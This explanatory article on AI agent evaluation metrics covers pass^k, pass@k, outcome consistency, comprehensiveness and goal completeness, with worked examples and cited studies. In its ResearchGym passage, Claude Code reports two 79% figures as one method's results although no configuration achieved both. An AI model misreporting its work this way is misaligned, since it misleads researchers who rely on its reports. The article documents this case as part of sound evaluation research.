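The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

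Agent C's score of 0.55, for example, is the average of four rows that score 1, four that score 0.36 and two that score 0.04.

The measure gives high scores to agents that fail consistently, so it can mislead when used to compare real agents. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website with the study's results, lists an agent that succeeds in 16.7% of trials but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. Another agent succeeds in 50.3% of trials and scores 0.55. The first is more predictable, mainly because it fails so often. Anyone using the measure to choose an agent also needs to look at the mean success rate.

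Scores also depend on the number of trials. An agent that succeeds half the time in every environment should score 0, but with five trials it will score 0.20 on average, because five trials can't split evenly and the results will often be more lopsided than three to two. Princeton chose to describe the observed runs rather than correct for this, so comparisons are fair only between agents with the same number of trials.

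The first version of the study used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still described in March 2026. It divided the sample variance of the trials by c/n × (1 − c/n), subtracted the result from 1 and replaced any negative number with 0. When results are mixed, the sample variance is slightly larger than c/n × (1 − c/n) because it divides by n − 1 instead of n. With five trials, the ratio was 1.25 in every environment with mixed results. The formula therefore gave −0.25, which became 0, so an environment with four passes in five received the same score as one with two passes in five.

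The old measure was therefore just the share of environments with unanimous results. Agent C would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.55. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final paper. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reports outcome consistency from 0.30 to 0.75. On the corrected tracker, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also added newer models and fixed problems in their harness between the two versions, so the new formula may not explain the whole difference.

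### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The Princeton study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

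Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if its model had that setting. The researchers then repeated the tests with reworded requests, with tool failures and with changed data formats. After an agent finished a task, they also asked it how confident it was.

They combined the results into an overall reliability score that gives equal weight to consistency, robustness to the changed conditions, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. Consistency is itself an average of three parts: outcome consistency, whether the agent takes similar actions each time, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

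Accuracy (the mean success rate) rose steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a problem and so varies more between runs.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models and had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it couldn't show whether the pattern had continued.

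Outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the overall score, so Princeton's headline result mostly reflects qualities other than repeated success in the same environment. For example, an agent that succeeds every time by different routes loses points for varying its actions, although many users would not mind. On Sierra's banking tasks, pass^4 more than doubled while the mean rose by about half. This does not contradict the Princeton result, because pass^k rises when an agent becomes more capable, and the Princeton measures are meant to exclude capability.

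Accuracy and reliability scores are also hard to compare. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest agents have fairly high reliability scores, so there is less room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, and that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that pace to hold, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In the study's favour, they fixed their list of measures before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that showed the least progress.

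The researchers warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use, although most agents in the KTH study varied more at that setting.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Reliability should be measured separately because two imperfect agents can have the same accuracy and still differ as much as Agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make the separate measure unnecessary only if they reached perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

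How much pass^k adds to the mean success rate depends on how high the mean is. With a mean of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, depending on how the failures are spread over environments. With a mean of 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%, so a separate measure adds little. Outcome consistency is also constrained when the mean is high, and an agent with a mean of 95% can't score below 0.81.

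But the range widens again when the agent repeats a task many times. If p = 0.99 in every environment, 100 attempts at one of them all succeed only 37% of the time. At p = 0.999 the figure is 90%. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, though this is a judgement and not a result of the study. The objection is weaker for agents that repeat the same job thousands of times alone than for those that do each job a few times under human review.

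High consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that offered the same ideas every time would get a perfect consistency score but be of little use.

### What reliability cannot show

In engineering, reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and fixed limits on its operating conditions. A results table provides these only for the test. In use, people may send the agent different requests, and its tools and data may change.

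An evaluator who knew p exactly for every tested environment would still not know it for any other. More trials make the estimates for the tested environments more precise, but Milletarì and Kundu stress that extra trials can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Pass rates can differ greatly between environments. In Sierra's results, the best model passed 25.5% of trials on the new banking tasks when leading models were regularly passing more than 80% in the older customer-service tests.

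Repeating a test under the same conditions also can't show how the agent performs when those conditions change. The Princeton researchers found that most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but several lost accuracy on reworded GAIA questions. A different wording could lead the agent to run a different web search, and the early misunderstanding would then affect every later step. When Agarwal and colleagues interfered with the results of an agent's tool calls, its estimated chance of success on a task that involved filing a payment dispute fell by 80 percentage points, although the estimate comes from groups of only eight runs.

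Finally, a failed trial counts the same whether it does no damage or a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other sometimes deletes documents permanently. The two could have the same success rate in every environment, and then their pass^k and outcome consistency would also be the same.

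The Princeton study therefore scores harm separately. A language model reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules and rates how serious they are. A higher harm score means milder violations. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The most consistent agent on the Princeton tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.87 but scores 0.47 for harm. Another agent is almost as consistent, at 0.85, but scores 0.88. Both agents rarely break the rules, but the first agent's violations are more serious.

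## Measuring how many environments are ever solved

Comprehensiveness is the share of environments that an agent solves in at least one trial. An environment solved in one of five trials counts as much as one solved in all five. Extra trials can raise this share but never lower it, so an agent given more trials can look more comprehensive without being any better.

An agent with p = 0.1 in every environment would on average solve 41% of them at least once in five trials, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. Anyone comparing two agents has to check that the more comprehensive one didn't just get more trials.

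### How pass@k works

The measure pass@k removes this advantage by fixing k separately from n, just as pass^k does. Since k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, for example, three attempts all fail 34% of the time, so at least one succeeds 66% of the time.

The estimate again comes from groups of k trials. In the row pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, only one of the ten pairs contains two failures, so for k = 2 the estimate is 9/10, or 90%. The general formula is

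1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

The numerator now counts the groups of k trials in which every trial failed. With fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the pass^k estimate.

As with pass^k, the evaluator calculates an estimate for each environment and then averages the estimates. For Agent C and k = 2, four of the ten estimates are 1, one is 0.9, one is 0.7, two are 0.4 and two are 0. They add up to 6.4, so pass@2 is 0.64.

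| k | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When k = n, pass@k equals the comprehensiveness over n trials. Agent B's pass@k is already 1.00 at k = 4 because the agent passes at least two of its five trials in every environment, so any four of those trials in an environment include a success.

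Using the observed rate in place of p produces an underestimate here rather than an overestimate. For Agent C and k = 5, it gives 0.73 instead of 0.80.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, credit the unbiased estimate to Mark Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 for models that write computer programs. A failed program does little harm in such tests, but an agent that sends emails or moves money can do harm on a failed attempt. Pass@k does not measure that harm.

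### Comparing agents with different numbers of trials

Suppose a second evaluator tests another invented agent, Agent F, ten times in each of the same ten environments. It succeeds 10, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 times. Agent F has solved nine environments at least once and Agent C has solved only eight, but Agent F had twice as many trials.

To compare the two fairly, the evaluator can calculate pass@5 for both. In each of the three environments where Agent F succeeded once in ten trials, half of all possible groups of five trials include that success, so each environment contributes 0.5 to the total. Agent F's average is 0.73 and Agent C's is 0.80. Agent F is therefore less comprehensive over five attempts, even though it solved more environments in its own test.

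The comparison works for any k up to the smaller number of trials. Each row uses its own n, so the number of trials can also differ between rows, for example when a server failure spoils some of them. But the evaluator must not choose n based on the results. Someone who runs trials in an environment until one passes will overestimate the agent's chance of success there.

### How the curve grows

Attempt k + 1 adds to the score only if it succeeds after the first k attempts all failed, so its contribution is the average of p(1 − p)^k. Each attempt therefore adds no more than the one before it. Agent C gains 14 points from the second attempt, then 7, 5 and 4 from the next three.

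How fast the gains shrink depends on how p varies between environments. Bjarnason and colleagues report that Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 63.5% of problems with one attempt and 76.2% within five. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 99% within five. It solved fewer because it had little or no chance on many of the problems, where a few retries rarely help.

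Within a single environment, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. The average over many environments shrinks much more slowly, because the easy ones are soon solved and the hard ones remain. Suppose p, the success rate per attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across environments. The share of environments still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 99. If p were 0.5 everywhere, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved.

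As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of environments in which the agent has any chance of success. No finite test can measure that share directly, because p can be above zero even when a row contains no successes.

Training can raise pass@1 without changing pass@k much at larger values of k. Milletarì and Kundu compared pass@k for their Qwen model before and after the extra training that had raised its mean success rate. Over five attempts, the difference between the two versions was small enough to be due to chance, and over 20 attempts their results were almost the same. On 35 of the 507 tasks, neither version passed a single trial. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks that it could already solve sometimes. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k describes only the current model and is not an upper limit on what further training could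 achieve.

### Why more environments cannot replace more trials

Developers often want to know pass@k for a much larger k than is practical to test. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that a "success" can be something unwanted, such as a user getting a model to break its safety rules. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs to know how often that happens over a huge number of attempts.

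The unbiased estimate works only up to k = n, because a group of six trials can't be drawn from five. Singh and Singh prove that, in general, n trials per environment don't determine pass@k for any larger k, even with unlimited environments, so the limit isn't specific to this formula.

Two more invented agents show why. Agent G succeeds 10% of the time in half of its environments and 90% of the time in the other half. Agent H never succeeds in 32% of its environments, always succeeds in another 32%, and succeeds half the time in the remaining 36%. An evaluator runs three trials in each of a very large number of environments. For both agents, 36.5% of the environments have no successes, 13.5% have one, 13.5% have two and 36.5% have three. These results cannot distinguish the agents, even though G could solve every environment given enough trials and H would never solve 32% of them.

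| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| pass@3 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| pass@4 | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| pass@10 | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| pass@50 | 99.7% | 68.0% |

More environments would only confirm the same four percentages. A fourth trial in each would begin to separate the agents.

The mathematical reason is that pass@k can be written in terms of the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to p^k. Statisticians call these averages the moments of the spread of p. For three attempts,

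pass@3 = 3 × (average p) − 3 × (average p²) + (average p³).

The kth moment is also pass^k. For example, the average of p² is the chance that two attempts both succeed. Agent C has pass^1, pass^2 and pass^3 of 0.50, 0.36 and 0.29, so its pass@3 is 1.50 − 1.08 + 0.29 = 0.71, as before. With five trials, we can estimate only the first five moments, so we can't estimate pass@6, which also depends on the sixth.

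Most results leave a range of possibilities, but there are exceptions. If the trials within each of a vast number of environments either all succeeded or all failed, p would have to be 0 or 1 in each environment, and retries would never help.

Singh and Singh also give a range that holds however p varies across environments. If a share u of environments is unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number k of attempts lies between u^(k/n) and u. Agent C leaves 20% unsolved after five attempts, so it would leave between 4% and 20% unsolved after ten, and its pass@10 lies between 80% and 96%. It would be 96% if p were the same in every environment, and 80% if the agent could never solve the environments it left unsolved. This calculation treats the 20% as exact, but an estimate from ten environments has a large error.

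Using the full set of counts gives a narrower range. To see how narrow, Singh and Singh used data that Bradley Brown and colleagues published in 2024, in which Llama 3 models attempted each problem 10,000 times. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones, then calculated the range for the share of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given only 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems. MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

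| Problems and model | Unsolved after 16 attempts | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range implied by 16 attempts | Range implied by 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.80% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

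The ranges are wide at 16 attempts because so few trials barely distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones. A model with p = 0.005 on a problem fails all 16 attempts 92% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

For the larger model on MATH, the top of the range is about 2,600 times the bottom, which corresponds to a pass@1000 between 92% and almost 100%. That may be precise enough for estimating roughly how many problems the model can solve, but it is too wide a range for comparing two models by the few problems that each leaves unsolved.

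At 64 attempts the ranges shrink almost to zero, but these figures describe four selected cases and leave out the error from having a limited number of problems. Singh and Singh also built artificial sets of problems that differed only in the easy ones. Across these sets, the relative width of the range at 16 attempts varied by a factor of 28, so an evaluator can't safely guess the width from the number of hard problems.

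### The case for forecasting

Researchers can still predict pass@k for k greater than n if they assume how p is distributed. Kazdan and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. They choose the numbers that make the observed success counts most likely, then calculate pass@k from the resulting curve.

A beta distribution that matches agent C's pass@1 and pass@2 also comes close to the rest of its results, with 0.78 at k = 5 instead of 0.80. It predicts that the agent would solve 86% of environments within ten attempts and 97% within 100. But the two blank rows could be environments that the agent can't solve, in which case it would never get past 80%. The beta distribution assumes that no environment has p exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase.

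Kazdan and colleagues developed the method because they found serious flaws in the usual one, which plots pass@k on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. The points come from the same trials, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. The true curve may also straighten only at large k, or never, so a line fitted at small k can have the wrong slope.

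They tested both methods, and a third from earlier research, against data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Each method used only about one to 100 attempts per problem to predict results for up to 1,000 attempts. The beta method was at least as accurate as the others for every model and sample size they tried.

They also suggest spending more of the budget on problems that the model has not yet solved. For large k, the model will almost certainly solve a problem whether p is 0.25 or 0.75, so the forecast depends mostly on problems with p close to zero. In simulations, this approach helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

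Singh and Singh checked the same kind of forecast on their four cases, using the counts expected from 64 attempts per problem. They first adjusted the success rates slightly, so that a problem with no success in 10,000 attempts still had a tiny chance of one. On three of the cases, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was somewhat pessimistic. For example, it predicted that the smaller model would leave 8.7% of MATH problems unsolved, while the adjusted data gave 6.6%. On GSM8K it was far too optimistic, predicting 0.001% unsolved instead of 0.21%. The model solved 126 of the set's 127 problems in more than 20% of attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000. A smooth curve fitted to the 126 easy problems gives almost no probability to a problem so much harder.

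These results don't contradict the tests by Kazdan and colleagues. A forecast can be the best available method on most benchmarks and still fail badly on one with an unusual spread of difficulty, and the first n trials may not reveal whether a benchmark has such a spread. Singh and Singh accept that forecasts can be useful, especially when someone has checked them against attempts left out of the fitting, but they object to presenting a forecast as a measurement. The title of Pahan Dewasurendra's 2026 paper, *Extrapolation is an assumption*, makes the same point. According to Milletarì and Kundu, the paper studies confidence intervals for pass@k and the limits on predicting it beyond the attempts observed.

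Other researchers use assumptions about p to get better estimates from few trials. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, use results on the rest of the benchmark to help estimate the agent's chances on a task with few successes. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable and misleading rankings when trials are few, so they rank models by estimates of the underlying success probability instead. That may give a steadier ranking, but it measures something different from pass@k, since agents A and B have the same average chance of success and only one of them benefits from retries.

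All these forecasts assume that each attempt starts fresh and that p stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures, so their curves don't apply to retries with memory.

### Goal completeness

The same kind of count can be made within a single environment that has several goals. Goal completeness counts the goals in the union of the trials, meaning those the agent reached in at least one trial.

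Suppose an agent reviews a program with six known faults, and the evaluator runs five trials.

| Trial | Faults found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 5 | none |

Together the trials found four of the six faults, a goal completeness of 67%. No single trial found more than two, or 33%, and the average trial found 23%. The combined score is higher than the best trial's score whenever different trials reach different goals. An agent could score 100% without finishing the job in any trial, if one trial reached half of the goals and another reached the rest.

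Goal completeness grows with the number of trials for the same reason that comprehensiveness does, and the evaluator can also apply the pass@k formula to each goal. In the example, fault 1 has three successes in five trials, fault 2 has two, and faults 3 and 4 have one each. The expected share of faults found is 23% for one trial, 40% for two, 52% for three, 60% for four and 67% for five. The evaluator needs a record of which goals each trial reached, because the overlap between trials cannot be calculated from the number of goals alone.

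The union is useful in practice only if someone can combine the results. A programmer can merge five lists of faults and fix everything on them, but some other results can't be combined. In one *ResearchGym* project, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to improve a method for matching images with captions. One configuration it produced picked the right caption for 79% of images but the right image for only 0.1% of captions, and a second had the opposite strengths. The agent reported the two 79% figures as the results of a single method, though no configuration achieved both, and the researchers rejected the result.

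### Forty simulated networks

*Incalmo*, the Carnegie Mellon University study that tests a system on simulated computer networks, reports comprehensiveness, reliability and goal completeness from the same trials. The researchers ran five trials of up to 75 minutes in each of 40 environments. Each environment is a network with two to 48 critical assets.

A trial succeeds if the system obtains at least one asset. The researchers measure reliability by the number of successful trials out of five, and they call goal completeness "TotalAcquisition". The table compares their system with the best of the earlier systems they tested. Both used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.

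| Number of environments, out of 40 | New system | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| Every asset over the five trials together | 9 | 0 |

The new system's comprehensiveness over five trials is therefore 92.5%. It was perfectly reliable in 70% of the environments, had mixed results in nine and failed every time in three. Its mean success rate must therefore be between 74.5% and 88%, depending on how many trials succeeded in the nine mixed environments.

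Its goal completeness was much lower. The system had some success in 37 environments but obtained at least half of the assets in only 21 of them. Someone who read only the first row of the table might conclude that it had nearly completed the benchmark. The earlier system never obtained more than 24% of the assets in any environment.

The new system obtained more assets than the earlier one in 37 environments and tied with it in the other three. The new system obtained nothing in three environments, which must be the ties, so the earlier system obtained nothing there either. Using both systems would therefore not have raised the number of environments solved.

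Averages of goal completeness need care when the number of goals varies so much. One extra asset adds 50 percentage points in a network with two assets and about 2 points in a network with 48. Averaging the shares gives each network equal weight, while pooling all the assets gives the largest networks most of the weight. Either method can be reasonable, but evaluators have to say which one they used.

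### What a single success shows

ResearchGym's agent attempted five research projects three times each and beat the best existing method in only one of the 15 runs. Its comprehensiveness over three trials was therefore one project in five, or 20%.

The successful run was on a project about explaining the predictions that a model makes from time series, such as sensor readings. On one of the two main metrics, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the best existing method and 0.463 for the solution that the researchers had withheld from the agent, which came from a paper honoured at a leading conference. On the other metric, the agent's best score was 0.525, below the existing method's 0.573 and the withheld solution's 0.602, but its gain on the first metric was large enough to put it ahead on average.

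If the grading is correct, this run proves that the agent's chance of success on the project is above zero, however many other runs fail. The record of the run adds some support, because the researchers found that the agent had developed a new method, kept track of its experiments and recovered from errors. A success with no such explanation would be easier to attribute to a lucky guess. An agent that picks at random from four possible answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A single run wrongly graded as a pass is also enough for an environment to count as solved.

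One success in three trials is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. The chance of exactly one success in three trials is 24% if the agent's success probability is 0.1 and 29% if it is 0.6. In the other two runs of the project, the agent's average score on the first metric was about 0.20, less than half the existing method's.

The single success also doesn't show that the agent is better suited to this project than to the other four. If its chance of success were one in 15 per run on every project, it would fail all three runs of any given project 81% of the time. One success on one project and none on the other four would therefore be unsurprising.

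When projects have scores as well as pass/fail results, the best score from several runs can mislead in a similar way, because adding runs can raise it but never lower it. On a project about teaching a model new categories without losing old ones, ResearchGym's agent reached 80.4% accuracy in its best run but averaged 30.8% over three. Even the best run was below the existing method's 86.8%.

More runs might not have helped much on that project. The researchers examined over 20 attempts at it, including some from other experiments in the study, and found that the agents used the same basic approach every time, though they gave it different names. The researchers also resumed the best run of each project with another 12 hours and another $10 to spend on the model, but most of these runs made no further progress.

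## Reading the two measures together

The mean success rate is the average of p, the agent's true chance of success, over the environments. Pass^k and pass@k reflect how much p varies around that average from one environment to another. Pass^k depends mostly on the environments where p is high, and pass@k mostly on those where it is low.

### Same mean, different spreads

The table gives both scores at five attempts for four ways in which p could vary. The mean is 0.5 in every row.

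| How p varies over environments | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every environment | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally common | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Most values close to 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 in half of the environments, 1 in the other half | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row follows a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a U-shaped curve from the family that Kazdan and colleagues use for forecasting. About a fifth of the environments have p below 0.1, and another fifth have p above 0.9.

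Moving the environments' chances of success further apart, with the same mean, raises average pass^5 and lowers average pass@5. If p is 0.5 in two environments and changes to 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other, the chance of five successes rises from 3% to 17% in the easier environment. It can fall by only about 3 percentage points in the harder one, so average pass^5 rises to 9%. The chance of at least one success falls from 97% to 83% in the harder environment and can rise by only about 3 points in the easier one, so average pass@5 falls to 91%.

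Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share of environments in which some of the k attempts would succeed and others would fail. The next table splits the problems this way for two of the software agents in the KTH study.

| Agent | Mean | All five succeed | Mixed results | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

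If each agent had found every problem equally hard, the mixed share would have been 87% for the first agent and 89% for the second. Each agent's chance of success therefore varies widely between problems and is near 0 or 1 for many of them.

Bjarnason and colleagues take Devstral-2's smaller gap as a sign that stronger agents solve problems more consistently. Its higher mean doesn't explain the difference, because if all the problems were equally hard, the two gaps would be almost the same. But the agents differ in both model and harness, and two agents are too few to establish a general pattern.

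According to the introduction to the KTH paper, the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance is 24.9 percentage points. Both agents in the table have larger gaps, with pass@5 exceeding pass^5 by 37.4 points for one and 27.1 for the other. The 24.9 figure is probably the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5, which leaves out the gap between pass^5 and pass@1.

### What a second attempt adds

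At k = 2 the two scores are tied together. In one environment, two attempts both succeed with probability p², and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

The two probabilities add up to 2p. Averaging over environments gives

pass^2 + pass@2 = 2 × mean success rate.

An agent's two scores add up to twice its mean, so you can work out one score from the other and the mean. Agent C, for example, has scores of 0.36 and 0.64 and a mean of 0.50.

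The same thing happens when an evaluator just counts passes. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* describes two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 70.6% in one run and 72.8% in the other. It solved 66.4% in both runs and 77% in at least one. Each pair of figures adds up to 143.4% because each pair counts every pass once. In the second pair, a problem solved in both runs counts toward both figures, and a problem solved in only one run counts toward only the 77%.

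The only new information is how widely p varies, as measured by its variance. Pass^2 equals the square of p's mean plus its variance. Agent C's 0.36 is 0.25 from the squared mean plus 0.11 from the variance. Outcome consistency, the Princeton measure of agreement between trials, contains the same information, because its true value is 1 − 2 × (pass@2 − pass^2). For Agent C this is 0.44. The Princeton formula gave 0.55 because it overestimates the true value when there are only a few trials.

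A third attempt adds another fact about the spread, but the gap between the scores still depends only on the first two. For a single environment,

pass@3 − pass^3 = 3p(1 − p),

which is exactly one and a half times the gap at k = 2. The two runs of Qwen3.7 Max differ on 10.6% of the problems, so three runs should have mixed results on about 15.9%. Two runs cannot show where pass^3 and pass@3 themselves lie.

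From k = 3 onwards, an agent can beat another on both scores without having a higher mean. In the first table, the agent whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5, a pass^5 of 0.17 and a pass@5 of 0.83. A second agent that always succeeds in 20% of environments and succeeds 37.5% of the time in the rest has the same mean, but its pass^5 is 0.21 and its pass@5 is 0.92. It scores higher on both because it has more environments where it never fails and none where its chance of success is near 0. Reporting both scores at k = 5 therefore reveals more than reporting either alone.

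### Raising an average to a power

A benchmark average does not show how much success rates vary across environments, so no formula can convert it into pass^k or pass@k. Raising the average to the power k gives the right pass^k only if the success rate p is the same in every environment. Qwen3.7 Max averaged 71.7% over its two runs. Squaring that gives 51.4%, but the model solved 66.4% of the problems both times. The same assumption predicts one success and one failure on 40.6% of problems, almost four times the true figure.

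*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for agent tests. It argues that pass@k makes agents look ready for use when they are not, citing an agent that scores 97% on pass@3 but only about 34% on pass^3. It attributes both figures to "empirical testing" of one agent on the same tasks.

The source they cite, Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), is a consultancy's guide that contains no such test. It assumes an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and calculates the two scores from that number, as 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and 0.7³ = 34.3%. The same passage refers to an earlier explainer by Philipp Schmid, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), which works through the same example with an imaginary agent that rebooks flights.

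Digital Applied's statement that its pass^3 figures "hold for any agent at that per-trial rate" is true of a single environment but not of a benchmark average. An agent that averages 70% can have a pass^3 anywhere from 34.3% to 70% and a pass@3 anywhere from 70% to 97.3%. The quoted pair combines the lowest possible pass^3 with the highest possible pass@3. For a given average, the gap between the two measures is widest when all environments are equally difficult, so calculating them from the average alone exaggerates how much an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next.

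Schmid's own reading of the 34.3% is sound for a different situation, where the question is how often the agent would handle three consecutive rebooking requests. If the requests are drawn at random, the chance that it handles all three is the cube of its average success rate, however much that rate varies between requests.

### One curve for both measures

A fuller summary reports, for every threshold τ between 0 and 1, the share of environments in which the agent's success rate is at least τ. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) calls this share Cover@τ and proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ across thresholds.

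With five trials per environment, the observed curve has five steps. The table shows the curve for Agents A, B and C, and each step's weight in the two scores at k = 2.

| Success rate of at least | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Weight in pass^2 | Weight in pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 50% | 100% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
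| 80% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 0.4 | 0 |

The first row is each agent's comprehensiveness over five trials, and the last is the share of environments it solved every time. The plain average of an agent's column is its mean success rate, 50% for all three. Applying the weights to Agent C's column gives 36% for pass^2 and 64% for pass@2, the same as the earlier formulas. The two weights in each row add up to 0.4, twice the row's weight of 0.2 in the mean, which also shows why the two scores add up to twice the mean.

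The curve for the true chances is continuous. Pass@k gives threshold t a weight of k(1 − t)^(k−1), and pass^k gives it kt^(k−1). An environment with chance p counts towards the curve at every threshold up to p. Integrating the pass@k weights from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, and integrating the pass^k weights gives p^k.

At k = 5, about two thirds of the weight in pass@5 falls on thresholds below 20%, and about two thirds of the weight in pass^5 falls on thresholds above 80%. As k increases, the weights shift further towards 0% for pass@k and 100% for pass^k.

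If one agent's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k and pass^k are also at least as high for every k. When the curves cross, the better agent depends on the threshold. The curves for Agents A and B cross at 60%. Agent B solves more environments at least occasionally, but Agent A solves more environments in at least 80% of trials.

Pass@k alone can miss a reversal in how two agents rank. Suppose one agent has a success rate of p = 0.5 in every environment, while another has p = 0.9 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The first agent has the higher pass@k for every k, starting with 0.50 against 0.45 at k = 1. But if a job requires a success rate of at least 80%, the second agent meets that requirement in half of the environments and the first in none. The reversal shows up in pass^2, which is 0.25 for the first agent and 0.41 for the second.

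With few trials, an observed curve exaggerates the spread between environments, because chance adds variation to the observed rates. An agent with p = 0.5 in every environment would pass at least four of five trials in 19% of them, although the true share at a threshold of 80% is zero. Unbiased estimates of pass^k and pass@k avoid this problem but show less of the curve.

### Two agents with almost the same mean

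Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give a much clearer view of the spread by running 20 trials of each task. They tested 18 models on 507 business tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and staff support at a consultancy. Milletarì and Kundu used the same tasks in the comparison of Qwen models described earlier.

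The tasks work like those in τ-bench, with a simulated customer or employee, a database and a written policy. In one task, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system has been promoted and asks for write access. The agent checks the employee's role and tries to grant the access, but the tool returns an error because the employee already has access. The agent then has to find another way to make the change, which it failed to do in the trial that Li and colleagues describe.

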